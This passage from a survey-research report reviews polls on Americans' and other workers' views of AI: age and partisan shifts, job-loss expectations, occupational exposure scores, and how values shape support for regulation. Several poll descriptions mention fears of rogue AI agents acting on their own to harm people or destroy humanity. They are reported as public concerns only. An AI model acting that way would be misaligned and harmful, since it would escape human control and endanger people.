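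Young people's expectation of job losses rose sharply along with their concern about AI. Gallup found a 13-point rise in a single year (from 62 to 75 percent) in the share who expected job losses over the next 10 years. Economic stake could explain why the young became more concerned, since they have whole careers ahead of them, but the two beliefs don't move together in other age groups. Between 2024 and 2026, people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned about AI and slightly more likely to expect job losses. People over 65 are as concerned as anyone, although most of them have retired. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 8 percent of them worried about losing work to AI in February and March 2026.

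Polls also leave unclear how much personal threat young adults feel. In a May 2026 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 60 percent of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depended on. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people about losing their own job or hours, 29 percent of adults under 30 were worried, compared with 44 percent of those aged 30 to 49. The two results are compatible if young people fear for their parents' jobs, or for careers they haven't started, more than for the jobs they have now.

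YouGov found that 33 percent of adults under 30 were optimistic about AI's long-term effects, the highest share of any age group, while Pew, Gallup and the Annenberg center all found young adults unusually negative. The latter finding deserves more weight because those three pollsters recruit their panels at random, whereas YouGov polls people who have signed up to its panel.

### The polls of September 2026

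In September 2026, warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Several pollsters asked about AI that month. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll by the firm Public First for *Politico*. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports one by AP-NORC, a research center that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a third, again for *The Economist*. Quinnipiac University asked about human survival in its second AI poll of the year.

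| Source | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Express Tribune | September 13–15, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| YouGov | September 18–21 | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Labow | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, about 25% right, 8% too slow |
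| Quinnipiac University | Released September 30 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |

A fifth poll, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it.

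The 17 percent who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" may be an overestimate, because online polls of volunteers, which probably include Public First's, can badly exaggerate extreme answers. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) cites a volunteer poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a random sample and got 3 percent.

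Most people also fear other things more than human extinction. When Quinnipiac University asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own.

### How wording changes the result

Roser, who edits Our World in Data, compared five polls that used random samples and asked people for their overall view of AI. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. This section presents four of the polls, with Quinnipiac's figures updated to September.

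| Source | Choice offered | Negative | Positive | In between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McClain and Park | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative or positive impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 53% | 34% | Not offered |

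The positive share is 34 percent in the poll that offered no middle answer, compared with 9 to 18 percent in the three that did. Many people who choose "equal amounts" must lean one way or the other, and a good number lean towards AI. The comparison isn't perfect, because Quinnipiac also asked about people's own lives, and Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans expect better effects on themselves than on society. Still, the same public could produce both the 9 percent and the 34 percent results.

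Support for a pause similarly depends on the alternatives offered. When Public First offered two options, 48 percent wanted development paused because AI was already good enough, and 31 percent wanted it to continue. People who wanted slower development had to choose between the two. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47 percent chose, while 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

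Opinion on the pace of AI is steadier. Four polls in 2026 asked whether it was too fast:

- Fox News in January, as RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports: 59 percent too fast, 33 percent about right.
- Pew in February: 63 percent too fast, 19 percent about right, 16 percent not sure.
- YouGov in May: 71 percent too fast, 27 percent about right.
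- AP-NORC in September: 64 percent too fast, about 25 percent right.

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which may have drawn people who would otherwise have said the pace was about right. The differences between pollsters are big enough to hide a modest trend, so the September result can't show that the month's warnings changed anyone's mind.

### The parties change places

In YouGov's September poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. This poll alone can't establish a complete reversal of the parties' earlier positions, although the figures suggest one, because the earlier figures come from Pew's question about concern and excitement. YouGov's May poll can't establish one either, since it asked about pessimism (59 percent of Democrats, 46 percent of Republicans) rather than the seriousness of the risks.

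Responses to Pew's own question do show a reversal. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) covers responses up to June 2025, and Roser gives the figures for June 2026. The 2021 Republican figure is approximate because it is based on the gap of about 15 points reported in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

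| More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | about 46% | 31% | Republicans +15 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |
| June 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats +7 |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by similar amounts in both parties. After that, it rose by 10 points in one party and fell by 10 points in the other, and the national figure did not change. With nearly 3,500 respondents in 2026, a 7-point gap is probably not due to chance.

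It is also much smaller than the 24-point gap in YouGov's September poll. Every 2026 poll with a party breakdown finds Democrats more worried, but the gap varies widely. On whether development is too fast, it was 9 points in YouGov's May poll and 22 in AP-NORC's September poll. Among 2024 voters, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A June Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), found 61 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans worried about jobs in their own household. YouGov's 24-point gap may be so wide because it counts only people who chose "very serious", and the parties could differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry.

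Views of AI companies split by party at about the same time. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of companies' reputations, Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of them. In the same survey, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's polling, in which concern rose 5 points among Democrats and barely changed among Republicans over roughly the same period. People may misremember their earlier opinions, or they may have come to like the tools while worrying more about their effects.

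Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026. This was the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting.

### Why the parties changed places

Party identity, the obvious explanation, only partly fits the timing of these changes. President Trump has dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence, and his administration favours deregulation, which gives loyal Republicans a reason to relax and loyal Democrats a reason to stay worried. Republican concern fell between 2023 and mid-2025, a period that includes Trump's return to office. But of the 25-point rise in Democratic concern since 2021, 15 points came before the end of 2023. Republicans were also getting more worried then, so Democrats can't have been reacting against them.

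News is a better explanation for that first rise. Every age group and both parties became more concerned at about the time ChatGPT made AI familiar, as one would expect if people were learning from the same events. News could explain the changes after 2023 only if it pushed Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions, which would require them to follow different outlets or interpret the same stories differently.

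The effect of more recent news is uncertain. Quinnipiac found that 55 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March 2026, and 53 percent did in September, despite the warnings in between. YouGov, however, reported in September that concerns were rising quickly. Both could be right, because people can take rogue agents seriously without expecting to be affected by them in their daily lives.

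Changes in who belongs to each party are unlikely to explain most of the reversal. The Star cites such changes to explain the gap in job worries, noting that Democrats attract more college graduates and that Republicans have attracted more working-class voters since Trump's rise. But Republican concern fell 9 points in two years. If a tenth of Republicans had been replaced in that time, the newcomers would have had to be 90 points less concerned than the people who left to produce that fall. An influx of poorer voters should also have made Republicans more anxious about jobs, not less. In May, YouGov found that 56 percent of people with family incomes under $50,000 were worried about AI replacing jobs they relied on, compared with 47 percent of people with higher incomes.

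Young adults lean Democratic and have become much more worried, which might also have raised the Democratic figure slightly. Even if a quarter of Democrats were under 30, the 13-point rise in that age group since 2023 would add only about 3 points to the party's total.

A more serious rival explanation is distrust of whichever party governs. Gottfried and colleagues report that in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the shares were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. Democrats hadn't lost faith in regulators generally. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while only 36 percent trusted the United States to do so. Someone who thinks the government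 won't restrain AI has good reason to expect more harm from it, even with no wish to agree with their party.

This explanation also fits poorly with the years before 2023, when Democrats grew more worried under a Democratic president. It doesn't obviously explain why the parties came to differ in their confidence in companies, either. In 2024, about 60 percent of each party had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. In 2026, the figures were 53 percent for Republicans and 65 percent for Democrats. Distrust of the government could spread to companies if people see them as the administration's allies, but that effect would be hard to distinguish from party identity.

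The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effects on particular areas of life in two surveys, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. The gaps between the parties varied by area.

| Expect a negative impact on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental protection | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | 15 |
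| Personal privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | 4 |

The gap between the parties is widest on the environment, which divided them long before AI did. A 2025 poll in *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), found a gap of only 9 points on whether AI would do more to hurt than help the environment. Its question was worded differently, though, so it isn't clear that the gap has grown. People may be applying their existing views about pollution and business to a new technology, as readers of the nanotechnology text may have done.

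Opinion on data centers provides the best evidence that party loyalty alone doesn't explain views on AI. The Trump administration has promoted AI infrastructure, yet the share of Republicans opposed to new data centers in their own area rose from 39 to 54 percent between the two Annenberg surveys, while the share of Democrats opposed rose from 57 to 69 percent. Because 1,241 people answered both surveys, Annenberg could confirm that individuals had changed their minds, by an average of about 12 points across the whole sample. Rising electricity bills are one likely reason. In another poll covered by RealClearPolling, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, ahead of job loss at 21 percent.

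The same respondents' views of AI's overall impact were only moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between their spring and summer answers. Some of the change is survey noise, but it suggests that many people haven't settled on a view they would defend as part of who they are.

Partisanship probably contributed to the reversal after 2023, since party membership changes too slowly to explain it and news that everyone saw should have moved opinion in the same direction. Polls can't separate loyalty to a party from trust in its leaders or distrust of its opponents, but experiments that randomly assign party cues can at least isolate the effect of hearing where a party stands.

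### Concerns that still cross party lines

Republicans and Democrats want many of the same things from AI policy. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers should be high priorities for the government, with similar shares in each party. The parties also gave similar priority to promoting innovation, but they disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

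Democrats and Republicans also share some hopes about AI. In the Annenberg center's spring survey, 57 percent of each party expected it to be good for medical research. But in Pew's June 2026 survey, only about one in ten people in either party were more excited than concerned about AI in general. YouGov found that most Democrats and most Republicans thought AI was unlikely to bring economic gains for everyone. In the Annenberg center's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI.

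Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither. Beliefs about AI are also still a weak signal of party membership. Since 60 percent of Trump's voters see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, a Republican who admits to that fear is unlikely to face much disapproval from other Republicans.

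## Surveys of workers: occupation, AI use and fear of job loss

An economic stake in AI could make workers either more alarmed about it or more dismissive of it. Surveys mostly find more alarm. Workers whose jobs AI could do, and those who use AI a lot, rate their own risk of losing their jobs higher than other workers rate theirs. It is harder to tell whether they are alarmed because they have more to lose or because they have seen more of what AI can do.

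### Occupational exposure scores

To compare workers by their stake in AI, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on what the workers believe. Most use occupational exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform or speed up, whether or not the worker uses it. A widely used set of scores comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI. They took lists of each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a US government database. Human raters and an AI model then judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. In the version most later studies use, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average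 of its task scores.

Suppose that Dolores, the fictional hospital insurance clerk, has a job consisting of five equally important tasks. Real task lists are longer.

| Task | Could AI halve the time? | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write letters contesting refused claims | Yes, a chatbot alone | 1 |
| Summarise insurers' rules for colleagues | Yes, a chatbot alone | 1 |
| Check billing codes against patient records | Only with software connected to the records | 0.5 |
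| Enter payments in the hospital's accounts | Only with software connected to the accounts | 0.5 |
| Collect signed forms from patients on the wards | No | 0 |

Dolores's occupation scores 3 out of 5, or 0.6. This doesn't mean she has a 60 percent chance of losing her job, because if letters take half as long, the hospital might employ fewer clerks or contest twice as many refusals. The score also doesn't depend on whether she has used AI for these tasks. Workers in exposed occupations tend to use AI more, but managers use it more than their scores predict and office staff use it less.

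### How likely workers think they are to lose their jobs

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. From the second wave on, respondents estimated the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years.

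| Group | Average expected chance of losing job to AI |
| --- | --- |
| All workers | 20% |
| More exposed occupations | 21% |
| Less exposed occupations | 16% |
| Use generative AI at work | 25% |
| Don't use it at work | 18% |

A 20 percent chance of losing a job to AI within two years is high compared with workers' expectations of losing their jobs for any reason. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put that broader chance at 13 percent on average over the next 12 months, or about 24 percent over two years at that rate. AI alone would then account for most of the job losses that workers expect. The 20 percent may be inflated, since asking about one cause of job loss draws attention to it.

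Unlike most beliefs about AI, workers' average estimate of their own chance of losing their job to it can eventually be checked. If that estimate is right, a fifth of them will lose their jobs to AI within two years, which would be a catastrophe for the labour market. American workers as a whole are therefore not dismissing the threat to themselves, unless the true risk is even higher. Individual estimates vary widely, however. Among people who didn't use AI at work, 53 percent put their chance below 5 percent, compared with 40 percent of those who did use it. At the other extreme, 10 percent of users thought they would more likely than not lose their jobs.

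Comparing occupations is the most direct test of the effect of economic stake, because the exposure scores don't depend on workers' own opinions. Workers in more exposed occupations were more alarmed, but only by 5 points, so most of the disagreement must be between people in similarly exposed occupations.

The 7-point gap between users and non-users is less certain. Until March 2026, the researchers asked the question only of people who used AI at work, so all the non-users' answers come from the last wave. A general change in mood between waves could have widened or narrowed the gap.

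A comparison among users avoids that problem. For every ten extra hours a week that people used AI at work, they put their chance of losing their job 3.2 points higher. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, so we would expect someone who spent 25 hours to give an answer about 6 points higher. Hartley and colleagues compared people of the same age group, gender, race, education and occupational group, so the pattern doesn't just reflect differences between, say, programmers and plumbers. But the occupational groups are very broad. "Computer and mathematical occupations" includes both statisticians and web developers, and one may be much easier to replace than the other.

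Fear also varied with what people used AI for. The next table splits people who used AI at work into those with above-median and below-median fear, and shows how many in each group used it for various purposes.

| Used AI for | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
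| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

Hartley and colleagues think workers judge the threat to their jobs by what they see AI do. In their view, people who use AI to draft text find that it speeds up their work, while people who watch it write code or design systems see it doing the core of their job. This is plausible for programmers, but the survey didn't ask which tasks were central to anyone's job, and it is hard to see why a chatbot that helps with equipment maintenance would frighten a mechanic. Fear also varied among AI users in the occupations that most often used it for writing. Librarians put their chance of losing their job at 5 percent, lawyers at 11 percent, secretaries at 28 percent and marketing agents at 38 percent. These groups are tiny (only 14 marketing agents took part),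 but the differences suggest that workers also consider how easily an employer could do without them.

Heavy users may also be more afraid for reasons other than what they have learned from using AI. Some may have started using it because they already feared being left behind. Others may work for companies that are short of money, which push staff to use AI and also seem likely to lay them off. Hartley and colleagues worry about this problem, so they avoid using their own survey's figures on AI use to predict layoffs.

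### Layoffs and young workers

Hartley and colleagues also tested whether workers in exposed occupations had already begun to lose their jobs. They compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using job postings up to February 2025 and government survey data on job losses up to November 2025. Job postings fell slightly more in exposed occupations, and slightly more of their workers became unemployed, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

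That is good evidence against mass layoffs by late 2025, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. About 1.1 percent of workers moved from employment into unemployment each month. In occupations where exposure predicted ten points more AI use, the margin of error allows for an increase of up to 0.37 percentage points, or a third. Job postings did fall clearly, by 11 percent for the same ten points, when the researchers switched to an exposure score that Anthropic had built largely from records of how people use AI. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because struggling companies may adopt AI to cut costs, and those companies might have posted fewer jobs anyway.

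The evidence on young workers is more worrying. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Such a gap can exist without widespread displacement, because companies can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. People in their early twenties also make up a small part of most occupations, so a sharp fall among them may barely change an occupation's total employment. If reduced hiring explains the gap, a survey that asks workers about losing their jobs would miss many of the people AI has hurt so far, because they were never hired.

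The layoff data can't show whether workers are too frightened, because workers were predicting the next two years and the data end before, or soon after, most of them answered. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing job losses that haven't happened yet or misreading their experience with a tool that will change their jobs without ending them.

### White-collar and manual workers

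Julian Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, found a similar link between exposure and personal threat beyond the United States. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey and has a stake in public opinion about AI. More in Common, a polling organisation, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Of white-collar workers, 40 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. Earlier automation mainly threatened people who did routine manual work, so workers seem to have noticed that AI threatens different jobs.

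The Indian sample may inflate the 12-point gap between white-collar workers and the others. Indian respondents answered online, 84 percent of those in work had white-collar jobs, and Indians were especially worried about automation. They made up roughly 29 percent of the white-collar workers in the survey but only about 15 percent of the others. But even if Indians were 30 percentage points more likely than everyone else to expect replacement, this imbalance would produce only about 4 points of the gap.

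The finding seems to conflict with YouGov's May poll, in which Americans with lower family incomes worried more about AI replacing jobs they depended on. But worry depends on how bad a loss would be as well as how likely it is. A lawyer with savings may rate the risk of being replaced higher than a cleaner does and still worry about it less.

Workers who expect AI to replace them aren't always alarmed. Among people who thought AI would replace their own job, 23 percent of those who worked mainly for pay and about half of the rest also thought it would be good for the availability of work in their industry. Some of them may have been expressing a belief about AI's capability without expecting to be worse off. Jacobs also found that workers who thought replacement more likely tended to be more optimistic about AI's effect on national politics. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry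 were more pessimistic about politics, as one would expect if the question about industry jobs comes closer to measuring belief in AI's danger.

### Work as a source of identity

People can lose more than a salary when they lose a job. Jacobs asked respondents how important various rewards of work were to them and classified them by the kind they rated highest:

- Purpose (33 percent): fulfilment, learning and contributing to society.
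- Pay (26 percent): salary and benefits.
- Company (23 percent): belonging and socialising at work.
- Status (17 percent): recognition from others.

These shares hardly varied with income or between white-collar and manual workers. Many people scored equally high on two or three rewards, and Jacobs assigned them to the group for whichever of those rewards fewer people scored that high on.

One question measured attachment to work by offering respondents a guaranteed income if they quit. A fifth of workers refused even 120 percent of their salary. Those who worked for purpose refused more often (23 percent) than those who worked for pay (14 percent). Most people in all four countries considered work important to their identity.

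People who worked for status or the company of others felt more personally threatened by AI than those who worked for pay. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people protected their identity as workers by dismissing AI. Those who worked for pay worried most about AI's effects on society, while those who worked for status worried less about society despite fearing for their own jobs. Attachment to one's work seems to go with alarm about one's own position, but not necessarily about the rest of the country.

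Nationality complicates this comparison. American and British workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, and Danish and Indian workers thought the opposite. About 69 percent of the people who worked for status were Danish or Indian, while 67 percent of those who worked for pay were American or British. Differences between the countries would therefore produce much the same pattern even if motives had no effect. Jacobs reports that the survey's main patterns hold in the Western countries alone. After adjustment for country, people who worked for pay were still the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, so the result on worry for society is the more reliable of the two.

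In Jacobs's survey, workers who thought AI was likely to replace them would quit for a smaller guaranteed income than other workers would, especially if they worked for purpose or companionship. Perhaps they had begun to detach themselves from jobs they expected to lose. Another possible explanation is that a guaranteed income is worth more to someone who doubts that their salary will last. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

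None of this tests identity-protective cognition in Kahan's sense, which concerns loyalty to a group's beliefs. To test it, researchers would need a survey that measures what workers' colleagues think about AI and whether disagreeing with them has negative consequences.

### Worry for others and worry for oneself

Americans expected AI to affect other workers more than themselves even before most had tried a chatbot. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62 percent of adults surveyed in December 2022 expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, while 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves.

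Psychologists would call this a form of unrealistic optimism, the tendency to think that bad things happen to other people. But the workers' beliefs may also be accurate. If AI eliminated one job in five, four workers in five would be right to think that their own was safe. Jacobs also found that workers in Denmark and India thought AI would be worse for them than for society, so the gap is unlikely to come from a fixed feature of human psychology.

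Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, tried to get around the problem by testing whether the gap changes with AI use. The test uses about 5,100 employed people from the same December 2022 survey and the following equation, with the letters simplified here:

P = a + b × S + c × H + d × (S × H) + adjustments

P is 1 if a worker expects a major impact on themselves and 0 if not. S is 1 if they expect a major impact on workers generally. H is 1 for a "heavy user" of AI. The adjustments cover age, income, education, industry and other background characteristics, and Ford also reweighted the light users so that they matched the heavy users on these. The number b is how much more likely light users are to expect a major impact on themselves if they expect one on workers generally. Ford calls this the translation rate. For heavy users the rate is b + d, so d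 is the effect that the test is looking for. Ford considers three theories, which predict different values of d:

- Salience: using AI turns an abstract risk into a vivid one, so heavy users should apply their expectations about workers to themselves more often. In this case d is positive.
- Motivated reasoning: heavy users have seen AI make mistakes and can use them to reassure themselves that it could never do their job. In this case d is negative.
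- Fixed optimism: people think they are safer than others, whatever they learn. In this case d is zero.

The next table gives the estimated chance that a worker expects a major impact on themselves.

| | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't expect a major impact on workers generally | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Expect a major impact on workers generally | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| Translation rate (second row minus first) | 40.0 points | 50.3 points |

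Here d is 10.3 points (50.3 minus 40.0), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. (Ford's text once gives the translation rates as 49 and 59 percent, but those are the figures in the second row.) Ford concludes that familiarity with AI makes people take it more seriously as a threat to themselves, as the salience explanation predicts.

Differences by age and industry are also consistent with economic self-interest. Among people with the same expectations about workers generally, those aged 50 to 64 were about 10 points less likely than those under 30 to expect a major impact on themselves, and those over 65 were 20 points less likely. Older people have fewer working years left for AI to disrupt. People in information technology were 16 points more likely than people in hospitality to expect a major impact.

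The main result is weaker than it looks, because Ford measured "heavy use" by people's impressions of how often they interacted with AI. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) gives the wording of the question: "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" Ford counted anyone who answered "several times a day" or "almost constantly" as a heavy user. ChatGPT was two weeks old at the time, so few respondents can have had such chatbots in mind. They were more likely to be thinking of playlists, spam filters and shopping recommendations, if they knew that these involved AI. Kennedy and colleagues tested that knowledge with six questions. Among people who got all six right, 44 percent reported interacting with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12 percent of those who got two or fewer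 right. Ford's heavy users may therefore have been people who knew more about AI, whether or not they used it more.

The outcome is also ambiguous, because a "major impact" can be good. When Rainie and colleagues asked people whether AI would help or hurt them personally, 16 percent expected more help than hurt, 15 percent expected more hurt than help, and most of the rest expected equal amounts or weren't sure. Ford treats an expected major impact as concern, but many of the people in the bottom row of the calculation may have expected the impact to be good.

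Heavy users may also have had more exposed jobs. Ford argues against this explanation. In Ford's view, exposure should make people expect an impact on themselves whatever they think about workers generally, but heavy use made no difference among people who expected no major impact on workers. However, a programmer who thinks AI is overhyped has no reason to expect it to change her own job, however exposed that job is. Exposure should matter mainly to people who think AI is powerful, which is the pattern in the table. Ford accepts that separating the two explanations would require detailed exposure scores.

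A positive d counts against the idea that people who know AI well generally talk themselves out of worrying about it. It does not rule out motivated reasoning, because some workers have a motive to be alarmed, and Ford's version allows only for self-reassurance.

Hartley and colleagues' finding on weekly hours points in the same direction, and their study measured use much better and asked a question that was plainly about harm. In both studies, however, workers or their employers decided how much the workers used AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning AI use at random.

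## Surveys of ideology, values and trust

Occupational exposure explains only a little of the disagreement about AI, and values might explain more. Researchers have tested this by applying Kahan's scales to opinions about AI and by asking people who they think will gain and who will lose from it.

### Cultural values and support for AI

The most detailed test comes from O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* In April and May 2021, they surveyed 3,524 American adults, recruited online to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region. They also surveyed 425 students finishing an AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's programme. Most of the students worked in technology, though only 12 percent worked directly on AI.

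The survey measured four values, with four statements for each. Individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's scales. The other two were risk aversion (a dislike of taking risks in life generally) and scepticism of technology (discomfort with it and distrust of the people who develop it). One statement about technology was that it "has become dangerous and unmanageable".

Respondents then judged whether AI would benefit them and benefit society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government. They answered these questions about AI in general and about particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, policing and weapons.

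O’Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the public's answers with structural equation modelling, which fits several regressions at once. The researchers start by drawing a diagram of what they think influences what. In this one, values and background influenced perceived benefit, and all three influenced support. For a single value, the equations look like this:

perceived benefit = a × value + other influences

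support = b × perceived benefit + c × value + other influences

A value can affect support directly (c) or by changing how much benefit people expect (a × b). If one extra point of individualism raised perceived benefit by 0.3 points, and each point of perceived benefit raised support by 0.5 points, the indirect effect would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. The method also treats each value as a hidden trait that influences all four answers, so one badly understood statement distorts the results less. A computer then finds the numbers that best reproduce how the answers varied together. This can't confirm the direction of the arrows, because a diagram in which people first decide they like AI and then conclude that it will benefit them might fit just as well.

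The next table shows how much of the variation in each answer the model explained with and without the arrows leading from values.

| Answer | With values | Without values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| AI will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| AI should be used | 47% | 46% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 24% | 9% |
| Government should regulate AI | 20% | 8% |

Values at least doubled the explained variation in every answer except support for use, where perceived benefit accounted for most of the explained variation in both versions. The model fitted support for use less well than the other answers, so its percentages are less reliable. These results are weaker support for cultural cognition than they seem, because scepticism of technology, like some of Kahan's statements about government, is close to the opinions it is meant to explain.

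As expected, individualists supported AI more and sceptics of technology supported it less. Egalitarians and risk-averse people also tended to support it, which was unexpected because both groups usually distrust new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies.

The wording of the questions is another possible explanation. Kahan's scales mix statements that express a value with statements that reject it, but the mixed version worked badly in pilot surveys, so the final survey used only statements that express the value. People who agree with almost anything would then score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and might also agree that AI will benefit them. Consistent with this, individualism and egalitarianism were less opposed in the public sample than among the technology workers, and that difference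 shrank when the researchers dropped inattentive respondents. The main results barely changed, however, so careless agreement can't fully explain them.

### Why perceived benefit did not decide views on regulation

People who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more willing to see it used, but hardly differed from others on how to govern it. When the researchers dropped perceived benefit as a predictor, the share of variation their model explained fell only from 24 to 22 percent for support for careful management, and from 20 to 19 percent for support for government regulation.

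People who expect to benefit from AI have a reason to want it used, but they may think rules would either protect that benefit or get in its way. An investor may oppose regulation for fear that it will slow a product down, or support it for fear that one bad accident will destroy the market. Dolores, the hospital clerk, wants strict rules though she expects no benefit from AI. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues found that support for governing AI depended more on political orientation and individualism, which reflect people's views of regulation in general.

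City dwellers, people with high incomes and people in analytical jobs expected more personal benefit from AI than others did, yet they were more likely to want it managed and regulated. Older and more conservative people expected less benefit and were less keen on government regulation. Simple economic self-interest should have produced the opposite patterns, because people who hoped to profit from AI would have opposed regulating it. However, regulation was still abstract for most Americans in 2021, and self-interest tends to matter more once a proposal has obvious costs.

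Conservatives were less supportive than liberals of AI in general, but more supportive of using it in weapons and to predict where crime will occur. People seem to judge these uses partly by what they already think of the police and the army.

The technology workers rated AI's benefit to society 0.8 points higher than the public did on a five-point scale, and its benefit to themselves 1.0 point higher. They supported government regulation almost exactly as much as the public did. Their optimism could be motivated reasoning, since their careers depend on the technology. They were especially positive about self-driving cars (1.3 points above the public), but slightly less positive than the public about AI that recommends news and products, even though that industry employs many people like them. They were also younger, richer, more often male and less sceptical of technology than the public,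 and each of these traits was associated with support for AI in the public sample.

### Beliefs about winners and losers

People's broad values do little to predict what they expect AI to do. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) used a November 2023 YouGov survey to ask 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect firms, consumers and workers. Respondents judged, for example, whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive, and whether wages and hiring would rise or fall.

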